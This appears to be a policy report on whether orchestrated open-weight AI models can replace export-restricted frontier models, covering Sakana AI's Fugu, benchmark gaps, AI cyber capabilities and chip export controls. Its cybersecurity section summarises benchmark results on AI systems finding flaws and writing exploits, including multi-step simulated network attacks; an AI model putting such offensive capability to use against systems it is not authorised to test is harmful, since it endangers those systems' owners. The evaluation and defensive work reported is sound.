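### Sakana AI's steps towards open-weight models

In the summer of 2026, Sakana AI announced that it would add NVIDIA's Nemotron models to Fugu as workers. It expects them to help with coding, using tools and following instructions. Sakana AI says that Nemotron "can complement frontier models within Fugu's orchestration", so the company planned to combine open and closed models rather than only open-weight ones. NVIDIA's Kari Briski also described the project as a demonstration of open and closed models working together.

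The announcement gave no scores. The two companies plan to add Nemotron to Fugu and then measure how well it performs there. They would have to compare Fugu's results with and without Nemotron to show how much it contributes, and test Fugu without proprietary models to show whether it needs them.

Sakana AI also built a version of Fugu's orchestrator, or conductor, on Google's open-weight Gemma 4 and found it as good as the existing one. The company says it wants to offer different conductors as well as different workers so that it can meet the sovereignty requirements of various users in Japan.

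The open-weight part here is the model the conductor was built from. Sakana AI's further training taught it to orchestrate, so a country that wanted to run the conductor itself would need the weights from that training. Equally good orchestration also doesn't show how good the workers are. A conductor built on Gemma 4 that directs GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 would lose both workers under a new export control, just as the original conductor would.

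Still, the result removes one possible obstacle, which was that an open-weight model might be a poor orchestrator. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested how well general models, which lack Sakana AI's kind of training, direct a group of agents. GPT-5.4 was the best orchestrator on six of eight tasks. The open-weight models were less consistent across tasks. Kimi K2.5 was the most reliable of them on tasks that depended on delegating work, while the largest Qwen 3.5 model was better at combining the results. If training can bring a Gemma model up to the standard of Fugu's existing conductor, a country probably does not need a frontier model for orchestration.

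Nemotron and the Gemma-based conductor could in principle be part of a system built entirely from open-weight models. Sakana AI has not identified any of Fugu's published scores as coming from such a system. Fugu Max comes closest, since many of the models in its pool are open-weight, but its scores could still depend on the proprietary ones.

Sakana AI's researchers give differing impressions of how good the worker models in such a system would be. In an October talk that the company published, its chief scientist, Takuya Akiba, called recent open models "close to frontier models, and good enough for real work". Later that autumn, the company released JFinBench, a benchmark built from recent Japanese financial qualification exams. Open-weight models scored far below proprietary ones on these exams, even though they were drawing level on the main public benchmarks. A Japanese bank would learn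 more from JFinBench than from Terminal-Bench, and other countries may find similar gaps in their own languages and professions.

### Is the gain from combination as large as the gap?

Without a direct test, the best available check is to compare the size of the gap with the gains that researchers have measured. Gains in points are hard to compare across benchmarks, because a model that scores 95 can gain at most 5. A fairer measure is the share of lost points that the open-weight model would have to recover:

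share to recover = gap ÷ (100 − open-weight model's score)

The next table applies this to CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and for the better of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were both on sale when Z.ai released GLM-5.2.

| Tasks | GLM-5.2 | Better proprietary model | Gap | Share to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competitions (average of three sets) | 97.3 | 98.4 (GPT-5.5) | 1.1 | 40% |
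| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 91.4 | 95.5 (GPT-5.5) | 4.1 | 48% |
| FrontierScience, olympiad-level science | 74.5 | 79.5 (Opus 4.8) | 5.0 | 20% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 75.3 | 87.1 (Opus 4.8) | 11.8 | 48% |
| PortBench, rewriting programs | 41.7 | 78.0 (GPT-5.5) | 36.3 | 62% |

On the exam questions, ODSA recovered 35% of the points that DeepSeek V4 Flash had lost, 31% of those Gemma 4 had lost and 9% of those GPT-OSS-120B had lost. On software repair, Orchard recovered 30% of the lost points, which includes the effect of its other improvements. A good combination of open-weight models might therefore recover about a third of the lost points.

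That would be enough on FrontierScience, where GLM-5.2 would have to recover only a fifth. It might even be enough to match Mythos Preview, which scored 83.0 there and is one of the two models Sakana AI claimed to have equalled in June. GLM-5.2 would have to recover exactly a third to match it.

The gap on the three sets of mathematics competition problems is only one or two problems out of 143. The gap on GPQA Diamond is larger, at 4.1 points, but not quite large enough to rule out chance. A single open-weight model may already be good enough for a ministry that mainly wants answers to questions of this kind.

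Matching frontier models is much harder on software tasks. To match Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 would have to gain nearly half of the points it misses. Orchard's system gained less than a third of its missing points, starting from a much lower score. To match GPT-5.5 on PortBench, GLM-5.2 would have to gain 62% of its missing points. In the ODSA experiment, orchestration raised Gemma 4's score from 42.7, which is close to GLM-5.2's PortBench score, to 60.7. A similar gain on PortBench would leave GLM-5.2 about 18 points short of GPT-5.5.

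This check is rough because the gains come from different models and mostly from different tasks. Software also offers tests that a system can use to check its answers, so repeated attempts might help more there than on exam questions. A pool of several strong open-weight models could gain more than copies of one, but Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.5 make very similar errors, which makes this less likely. The check also gives the proprietary model no extra attempts, although its users could buy them too.

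A new open-weight model can also close more of the gap than an orchestrator does. In June, the orchestrator Fugu Ultra scored 82.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, beating Fable 5 and Mythos Preview. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a single open-weight model that Moonshot says scored 88.3. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had reached 90.6 by October, slightly above Claude Opus 5 at 89.1.

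Developers reported these scores themselves, on a public benchmark. Scores of this kind made DeepSeek V4 Pro look six months more advanced than it did in CAISI's tests. But Sakana AI's June claim relied partly on the same benchmark, and on that benchmark a country could have passed Fable 5's June score by waiting a few weeks for Kimi K3, without combining any models.

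## Can combined models replace restricted ones in cybersecurity?

Concern about hacking led to both Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview and the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A country cut off from these models would therefore miss their cybersecurity skills most, so cybersecurity is the hardest test of whether other models can replace them.

Losing access to a restricted model would affect defence as well as attack, because a model that can find a way into a hospital's network can also show the hospital what to fix. Organisations outside the limited group that first received Mythos Preview missed a head start on defence. Anthropic said it released the model to that group first so that its members could begin securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

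### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use. An exploit is a program or input that uses the flaw, for example to run the attacker's code on someone else's machine. An attacker needs both, but a defender can often repair a flaw without building an exploit.

Defenders benefit from a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers a flaw, perhaps crashing the program, without taking control of anything. It shows that the flaw is real, so they don't waste time on a false alarm.

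Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them. To measure exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

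Epoch AI found no good benchmark for how well models find software flaws, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 organisations. In May 2026 the number was 262% above its 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use of Mythos Preview, and much more searching could explain the rise even if the model was no better at finding flaws. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability, and it was minor. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

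The internet company Cloudflare had a similar experience when it ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. According to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), other frontier models in the same system found "a fair number" of the same flaws. They tended to stop after finding them, whereas Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack and prove that it worked. Cloudflare gave no figures, but the comparison is useful because only the model changed.

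The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could carry out a complete attack on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

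### Do other models already have these skills?

Anthropic wanted the government to lift its suspension of Fable 5, and argued that the capability shown to officials was "widely available from other models", including GPT-5.5. Anthropic was referring to one demonstration, in which the model read a particular codebase and fixed its flaws, and did not claim that GPT-5.5 could do everything Mythos 5 could.

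Independent evidence supports a broader version of the argument. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that AISI found GPT-5.5 to be among the strongest models it had tested and the second to complete one of its simulated attacks. The June order did not affect GPT-5.5, one of Fugu Ultra's worker models.

However, customers may not get the ability that the testers measured. In a later joint evaluation with AISI, CAISI (2026) switched off the safeguards on American proprietary models to measure their full ability, but the versions sold to the public keep those safeguards on. Models in such a pool can also become unavailable for the same reason that Fable 5 did. In late June, the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview because of national security concerns, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to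 defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026).

### Small models and the flaws credited to Mythos

The Prague-based security company AISLE has made the best-known case that defenders do not need Mythos. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, took flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview and gave the relevant code to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including the smallest, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

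The models' results differed on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. GPT-OSS-120b identified the whole problem, while Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, classified the code as secure. Fort concluded that no model was best at everything and that the system around the models matters more than any one of them.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that Fort helped the models a great deal by giving them the function containing the flaw, sometimes with a hint about what to look for, whereas a real search starts with a whole codebase. Fort acknowledges this and calls the results an upper limit on what the models would achieve alone, but adds that a well-designed system would narrow the search for the models.

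*Ulysses* (2026) suggests that knowing a flaw's location makes it easier to exploit. Its system, which builds exploits and checks that they work, succeeded on 4 of 25 web applications when it had to locate the flaw itself and on 10 when the researchers told it where to look.

The models also had trouble recognising safe code. When Fort gave them the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, only GPT-OSS-120b called it safe in all three runs. Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-20b reported a flaw every time.

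Because flaws are rare, such false alarms can far outnumber them. Suppose ten of a program's 10,000 functions are flawed. A model that flags all ten, but also flags a tenth of the safe functions, would produce 1,009 reports, and 99% of them would be wrong. If a second model removed nine in ten of the false reports and kept all the real ones, about 110 would remain, and about 9% of those would be real.

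Combining models therefore suits the search for vulnerabilities. Cloudflare found that a second agent, using a different model and told to disprove each finding, caught many of the false positives that the first agent would have missed when checking its own work. Running a proof-of-concept exploit is an even stronger check.

### Searching whole programs

AISLE's record on real software answers part of the objection, because nobody told its system where the flaws were. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort lists more than 200 publicly recorded vulnerabilities. In an April 2026 release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, the developers credited AISLE with five vulnerabilities and Anthropic with one of those five. On FreeBSD, AISLE and Anthropic each had three. Axios reported that AISLE also found six of 18 recently disclosed vulnerabilities in curl.

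The software's maintainers confirmed these findings, which makes them much stronger evidence than a test on isolated functions. They are less useful for ranking AISLE against Mythos, because the totals depend on how hard each company searched and Anthropic may have unpublished findings. Fort also limits the claim to finding and fixing flaws and does not say that AISLE matches Mythos at writing exploits.

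AISLE's record is good evidence that defenders can manage without Mythos, but not that a country cut off from restricted models could manage with open-weight models alone. Fort says AISLE's system can run on open-weight models, on the customer's own machines and without an internet connection. But the company has used a range of models, including Anthropic's, and its published totals do not break down the results by model.

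*Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* describes how an open-weight model searched a whole program. An orchestrator kept a written record of the investigation and sent each task to a specialised agent, all running on Z.ai's GLM 5.1. The agents found a flaw that had been in a widely used software library for 18 years and produced a proof of concept. The researcher then switched to Opus 4.7, a stronger proprietary model, and guided its analysis by hand to judge how serious the flaw was. A much smaller model could not run the workflow.

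The security training organisation SANS cites an April 2026 paper in which researchers used a multi-agent system with a mid-range open-weight model to find ten previously unknown vulnerabilities in Google Chrome. This is impressive because Chrome is a hard target. But such successes don't show how many flaws the system missed, which is what a defender most needs to know.

The Amsterdam company Hadrian used ordinary models in a structured workflow to search open-source applications, including a dozen used by the Dutch government. Techzine's *No Mythos, no problem* reported that Hadrian found hundreds of issues within hours.

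### Fugu-Cyber

Sakana AI released a cybersecurity version of Fugu on 21 July 2026. The company's *Introducing Fugu-Cyber* describes its performance as comparable to GPT-5.5-Cyber's and Mythos Preview's. The table gives the scores from the company's launch chart, as the website AgentPedia reported them.

| Benchmark | Fugu-Cyber | OpenAI's model | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 86.9 | 85.6 (GPT-5.5-Cyber) | 83.1 |
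| CTI-REALM | 72.1 | 67.3 (GPT-5.5) | 68.5 |

CyberGym contains 1,507 known vulnerabilities from real projects. The system being tested receives the flawed code and a description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. This tests the step between finding a flaw and exploiting it, so a high score doesn't show that a system can find flaws nobody has described or use a flaw to take control of a machine.

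CyberGym also distinguishes poorly between the best systems. Epoch AI considers it essentially saturated, meaning that the leading models score close to the maximum. Sakana AI has not published Fugu-Cyber scores for the newer, harder exploit benchmarks on which Mythos Preview stood out.

The scoring rule can change a system's CyberGym score by more than the gap between systems. *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) gives three scores for one version of MDASH, Microsoft's combined system for finding vulnerabilities. That version scored 96% when any crash counted, 90.4% when at least one attempt had to trigger the right flaw, and 86.3% when it had to choose a single final answer. Fugu-Cyber's lead over Mythos Preview is only 3.8 points, so it means little unless both systems were scored under the same rule and had the same number of attempts. Sakana AI did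 not publish those details at launch, according to AgentPedia.

CTI-REALM tests only defensive work. The system being tested reads reports about attackers' methods and writes rules that detect those methods in a network's activity logs. Fugu-Cyber's lead is clearer here, but the Mythos score may come from an early version. Epoch AI's CTI-REALM score was for that version, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

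Sakana AI has not disclosed which models Fugu-Cyber uses. In its terms for the wider Fugu service, it lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the outside providers. If Fugu-Cyber depends on them, it is as exposed to a US order as Fugu Ultra was in June. According to AgentPedia, Sakana AI also warns customers in those terms not to submit confidential information, which could be a problem for a ministry that wants to check its own source code. Customers must apply for access, and Sakana AI reviews each application by hand.

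### The Microsoft comparison

MDASH provides better evidence than Fugu-Cyber that combining models helps with real defensive work. Some of its agents look for possible flaws, others argue for and against each finding, and others try to trigger the flaws that remain. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that MDASH helped researchers find 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows, four of them critical. MDASH also found all 21 flaws that Microsoft had planted in an unpublished piece of software, with no false alarms.

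In May, MDASH scored 88.45% on CyberGym using only generally available models, about five points above the next entry. The task descriptions still mattered. 82% of the failures where it looked in the wrong part of the code came from tasks with vague descriptions that named no function or file.

Another country could not simply copy this result. Microsoft's security experts built the system, added knowledge of Windows that no public model has, and worked on their own company's code. Suleyman and Gallot list three models in the best version before August, all from OpenAI, so combining them offered no protection against losing that supplier. In the August version, a small Microsoft model handles up to 90% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 handles the hardest ones. A country could perhaps train a small model for the routine work, but it would still need a replacement for GPT-5.4.

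### Can open-weight models write exploits?

Individual open-weight models are well behind frontier models on the hardest attack tasks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, on short tasks. On the multi-step test "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 on average. AISI cautioned that the narrowing gap did not mean open-weight models would soon repeat the jump in capability made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

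Kimi K3 did better in July, averaging 17 steps and finishing once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. CAISI and AISI also tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which has 41 vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 vulnerabilities.

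Those tests used single models, and a combination might do better. The best evidence is *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (November 2026), which runs several open-weight agents in parallel with shared notes and expert knowledge. With GLM-5.2, it scored 97.5% on each of the benchmarks Cybench and CVE-Bench. Mythos Preview had already scored close to the maximum on Cybench, so the Cybench result is weak evidence about the remaining gap.

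With the newer GLM-5.3, the system solved 157 tasks in ExploitGym, a harder benchmark of 898 vulnerabilities. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 60–70% of these are exploitable in the intended way. If the researchers ran the full set, the system solved roughly a quarter of the solvable tasks. The paper concludes only that open-weight models can "approach" the frontier, but the result makes it harder to argue that exploit-writing will remain out of their reach.

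### Which defensive work can a combined system take over?

A country without Mythos can already use combined models to search its own source code for flaws. Benchmarks support this, and maintainers have confirmed many of the flaws found. The evidence is strongest for pools that include proprietary models. Open-weight models have also found serious flaws, so an organisation that cannot send its code abroad can reasonably use them instead, though it will probably need to do more checking. One benchmark suggests that proprietary models can also write detection rules.

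People still have to do part of the security work. Sakana AI warns that large organisations struggle to use even Mythos without security specialists and access to their own code. Cloudflare found that some repairs written by a model fixed the original flaw but quietly broke something else. A country short of security engineers would face these problems with any model.

No one has yet shown that a combined system can match Mythos Preview at turning flaws into working attacks. Defenders need that skill to test their own networks as a determined attacker would, or to work out which of hundreds of minor flaws an attacker could chain together. A power company could use open-weight models today to find and repair many weaknesses in its software, but if it failed to build an attack with them, it could not assume that an attacker with a Mythos-class model would also fail.

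## How much computing power does combination need, and how do chip controls limit it?

A country that combines existing models does not have to train a frontier model, which takes tens of thousands of AI chips according to Epoch AI. But each answer needs more computing power, because it takes several model calls. Export controls also work better on chips than on open weights, since nobody can copy a chip over the internet.

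### What the extra calls cost

Suppose a ministry owns enough chips to run one million model calls a day, and every call takes the same computing power. With one call per task, the ministry can handle a million tasks a day. A five-step workflow, the longest that Fugu Ultra plans, uses five times as much computing power per task, so the ministry can handle 200,000. If the system samples fifty answers per task, the ministry can handle 20,000.

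Real calls differ in how much computing power they use. The later steps of a workflow often use more than the first because they process the earlier answers as well as the question. Repeated samples from one model can use less. A model has to process a prompt before it writes anything, and a server can store the result and reuse it, which is called caching. Fifty samples from one model therefore require processing the question only once, while three different models must each process it because they can't use one another's stored results.

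Cheap workers can make up for the extra calls. Let F be the cost of one call to a frontier model, n the number of worker calls, w the cost of each, and o the cost of running the orchestrator. The combination breaks even when n × w + o = F, so each worker call can cost at most

w = (F − o) ÷ n

If the orchestrator uses almost no compute, five worker calls use as much compute as one frontier call when each uses a fifth as much, and fifty calls do when each uses a fiftieth. If the orchestrator uses a tenth as much compute as a frontier call, the break-even level for each of five worker calls falls from 20% of a frontier call's compute to 18%.

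Failed attempts also add to the cost of each solved task. Suppose a frontier call costs 10 cents and solves 80% of tasks, while a five-call combination costs 8.5 cents and solves 60%. The combination is cheaper per attempt, but it costs 14.2 cents per solved task, compared with 12.5 cents for the frontier model.

The break-even price is useful to a country that can buy either the frontier model or the combination. A country that has lost access to the frontier model should instead compare the cost of the combination with the cost of one call to its best remaining model. The combination nearly always costs more. Meng and Zhang's ODSA, for example, cost 9 to 22 times as much as a single answer.

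### How many chips would a national service need?

A country needs enough memory to hold the models and enough chips to handle everyone's requests at the busiest time of day. The second requirement is much larger. The estimate below uses Nvidia's B300, a current data-centre chip.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Size of each open-weight model | 1 trillion parameters, stored in one byte each |
| Parameters the model uses for each token | 40 billion, which takes about 80 billion operations |
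| B300 memory and price | 288 GB and $40,000 |
| B300 peak speed | 5,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 20% when reading, 5% when writing |
| Demand | 10 million requests a day, a tenth of them in the busiest hour |
| Length of each call | 5,000 new tokens read and 1,000 written |

The price comes from Epoch AI. The peak speed is calculated from that of the H100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's figures imply about 2,000 trillion operations per second for the H100, and *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) rates the B300 at about 2.5 H100s. The model's size is an assumption, but a plausible one, since the largest model in Marjanović and colleagues' pools had 1.6 trillion parameters. The shares of peak speed are rough guesses. Writing uses a smaller share than reading because the chip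 has to keep fetching the model's weights from memory.

The weights take up 1,000 GB. Four chips could hold them but would have little memory left for users' requests, so one server with eight chips is a reasonable minimum. Its chips would cost $320,000. A pool of three such models would need 24 chips, costing $960,000.

To serve the whole country, the system must handle 278 requests per second in the busiest hour. On these assumptions, one chip reads 12,500 tokens per second or writes 3,125, so each call occupies one chip for

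5,000 ÷ 12,500 + 1,000 ÷ 3,125 = 0.72 seconds

Multiplying 278 by 0.72 gives 200 chips for every call that a request needs.

| Way of answering | Calls per request | Chips | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 200 | $8 million |
| Three models, with a router choosing one | 1 | About 200 | About $8 million |
| Three models, all answering | 3 | 600 | $24 million |
| Three models in a five-step workflow | 5 | 1,000 | $40 million |
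| Fifty samples from one model | 50 | 10,000 | $400 million |

The number of chips needed depends far more on the number of calls than on the number of models. If caching let all fifty samples share one reading of the question, the last row would fall to about 4,600 chips. A service could save more by keeping methods that need many calls for hard questions. If 1% of requests used fifty samples and the rest used one call, 298 chips would be enough.

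The prices exclude servers, networking, buildings, electricity and spare capacity. The estimate also leaves out the orchestrator and the extra computation for very long prompts. If the chips ran at half the assumed speeds, the country would need twice as many.

Caching also affects the length of a call, the estimate's most uncertain figure. In one two-hour period, requests to the Chinese developer DeepSeek averaged about 98,000 input tokens. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), DeepSeek's servers had already stored the results for 97.2% of those tokens. That left about 2,800 new tokens per request, fewer than the 5,000 assumed here. Without caching, 98,000-token requests would need about eleven times as many chips as the estimate.

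Rich countries and many middle-income ones can therefore afford a five-step workflow for routine government work. Whether a country can get the chips depends partly on where it is.

### Who can buy American chips?

The Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which was never enforced, would have divided the world into three tiers. Close allies would have faced few limits, most other countries would have had caps on how many chips they could import, and countries under US arms embargoes would have had almost no access. The November 2026 rule abolished the tiers and set the present controls.

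The table shows who needs a licence for advanced AI chips under that rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security and Morrison Foerster.

| Buyer | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country | Need a licence, wherever the chips are |
| Buyers in other countries that US rules list over national security or missile technology | Generally need a licence |
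| Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Need a licence, unless the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States |
| Buyers in most allied countries, such as Japan and France | Generally need no licence for their own use |

The government added the five named countries because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged that chips sent there had a "higher-than-normal" risk of ending up elsewhere (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Lutnick can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. In the rule, the government also warns that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

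Suppliers may stop selling before the government refuses a licence. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia told the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in those countries that they cannot fill even existing orders. Indonesia is not an American adversary, but its government could now have difficulty buying its own servers if it wanted to follow Sakana AI's blueprint.

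### What may American companies sell to China?

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its controls on exporting chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. It now reviews licence applications for these chips case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* says a chip's total processing performance (TPP) must be below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles.

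The B300 exceeds both limits. Epoch AI lists its bandwidth as 8,000 GB per second and its peak speed as 13,500 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 54,000.

Chips that qualify must still pass independent laboratory tests in the United States, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). BIS still refuses applications by default to send the same chips to China from a third country. The Trump administration has also put a 25% tariff on H200s.

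The Chinese government may not want its companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. On the day BIS announced the eased export reviews, Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted David Sacks's comment that China was "rejecting" the H200. But *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

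Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China despite export controls. Part of their evidence is that China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. Some of that gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records their first destination. Some of the servers also contain no AI chips. But servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that many of those servers did contain AI chips.

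Smuggling weakens the chip controls on China as a whole, but smuggled chips are a poor basis for a public service because their supply can stop at any time and the buyer cannot easily get repairs from the manufacturer.

### What limits countries that can buy chips?

Japan and France can order Nvidia chips for a national AI service without an American licence, but money, delivery times and electricity still limit how many they can use.

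The $40 million for a five-step service is small compared with what governments spend on AI. The European Union is investing €20 billion in a network of computing centres. Chatham House, a British research institute, puts that investment at about 5% of the planned cost of Stargate, an American data-centre project. A government that only wants to run combined open-weight models does not need to match Stargate. One that also wants to train competitive models, or to give every company in the country access to heavy multi-model workflows, would need much more.

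Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, so an order for 1,000 would be a tiny share of its sales. But small buyers must compete with American companies that order far more and can commit to years of purchases. Chatham House expects the gap between supply and demand for AI infrastructure to grow over the medium term.

If each chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the five-step service would need about 2 megawatts, and taking fifty samples per request would need about 20. A single site could supply 2 megawatts quite easily, but 20 would probably require a new grid connection, which can take years. Chatham House thinks energy could plausibly become the main constraint on AI by 2030, even for the United States. Countries with cheap power or cool climates, such as Canada and Sweden, would then have an advantage over others with the same access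 to chips.

### How much can China do with its own chips?

Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, is the main alternative to Nvidia. Its site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye, writing for Epoch AI in November 2026, estimated that Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

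They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and estimated how much heat the units could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could use. This came to 286 megawatts across four buildings, one of which was not yet running. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips probably filled the buildings, and estimated that the chips had as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range would be about an eighth of Colossus 2.

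Huawei is even further behind in total production than at a single site. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia's production to equal 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies data to the processor. Chinese companies cannot yet make enough of it, and Huawei has relied partly on foreign stock that it bought earlier or smuggled.

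In December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system already handles substantial traffic from real users. In the two-hour period DeepSeek described, half of all answers began within 277 milliseconds, and each user received about 138 tokens per second, which is faster than most people can read.

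DeepSeek's account is good evidence that Chinese chips can run a capable open-weight model well, but caching made the results look more impressive. According to 凤凰网, each chip read 26,030 new tokens per second, or 929,600 when DeepSeek included tokens it had already processed. A service whose users kept submitting new documents would benefit much less from caching. The account also describes each chip's performance, whereas China's main problem is a shortage of chips. Shan and Patel (2026) wrote in October in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

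Huawei's disadvantage is smaller for running models than for training them. On paper, the Ascend 950DT, the version with faster memory, is about a fifth as fast as a B300 at arithmetic but has half its memory bandwidth. Arithmetic speed mostly limits how fast a chip reads prompts, and memory bandwidth mostly limits how fast it writes answers. On the assumptions above, the one-model service would need about 730 950DTs instead of 200 B300s. At Epoch AI's guess of $20,000 each, the Huawei chips would cost about $15 million instead of $8 million. The difference could be larger if Huawei's software uses its chips less efficiently than Nvidia's does. Epoch AI considers Huawei's software far less mature than Nvidia's, while Shan and Patel call it "already mature".

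China could therefore run a five-step service for its own ministries on a few thousand Ascend chips. Offering the same service to hundreds of millions of people and all of its companies while also training new models would be much harder.

Other countries cannot count on buying Huawei's chips. In September the company paused its plans for worldwide sales because Chinese demand exceeded supply, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that foreign customers could instead rent clusters of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips from 30 November. Brazil, for instance, could rent these to avoid depending on American chips, but it would then depend on a Chinese cloud company.

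### Do better algorithms weaken chip controls?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a lasting bottleneck, because developers can get more from the same hardware with better algorithms and model designs and more efficient ways of running models. Despite the controls, DeepSeek released a strong model at a much lower price than its American competitors, mainly by managing memory better and training on synthetic data.

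The Council on Foreign Relations takes the opposite view. It argues that China's demand for AI computing power is growing exponentially as models advance, so the chip shortage will get worse. Multi-model workflows support this reply, because they turn extra computing power directly into better answers. The number of chips a country needs is proportional to

tasks × calls per task × computing power per call

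Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed per call, while combining models increases the number of calls per task. If each call needs a fifth of the computing power but the country makes five calls per task instead of one, it needs as many chips as before. It gets better answers, but the controls still limit how much AI it can run. People also tend to use AI for more tasks when each call needs less computing power.

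Efficiency matters most to a country that needs a fixed level of performance. If GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 is good enough to process tax forms, every improvement in efficiency reduces the number of chips the tax office needs, and controls on the newest hardware gradually matter less. The controls still matter when a country wants to keep up with American companies, because those companies can use the same algorithms and orchestration methods on far more chips. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit the computing power of Chinese companies.

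The November rule can limit combination directly. It requires a data centre outside the United States to have a licence if the American chips it uses to serve Chinese companies have a combined TPP above 12 million. The 200 B300s for the one-model service have a combined TPP of 10.8 million, which is under the threshold, while the 1,000 for the five-step workflow have 54 million. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough capacity abroad to run the one-model service without the data centre needing a licence, but not enough to run the workflow.

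### Renting chips from a foreign cloud company

A country without enough chips can download open weights and run them on rented machines. If the cloud company ends the contract, the country still has the weights but may have nowhere to run them. Chatham House observes that most countries' cloud computing depends almost entirely on American providers. Even a pool of models from China, France and the United States could therefore run entirely on machines that one American company controls.

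US regulators have recently paid much more attention to rented chips. BIS (2026) said the November rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on physical shipments. Because BIS does not regulate cloud services, it attached the new condition to the chips. Data centres must find out who owns their customers, and those already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

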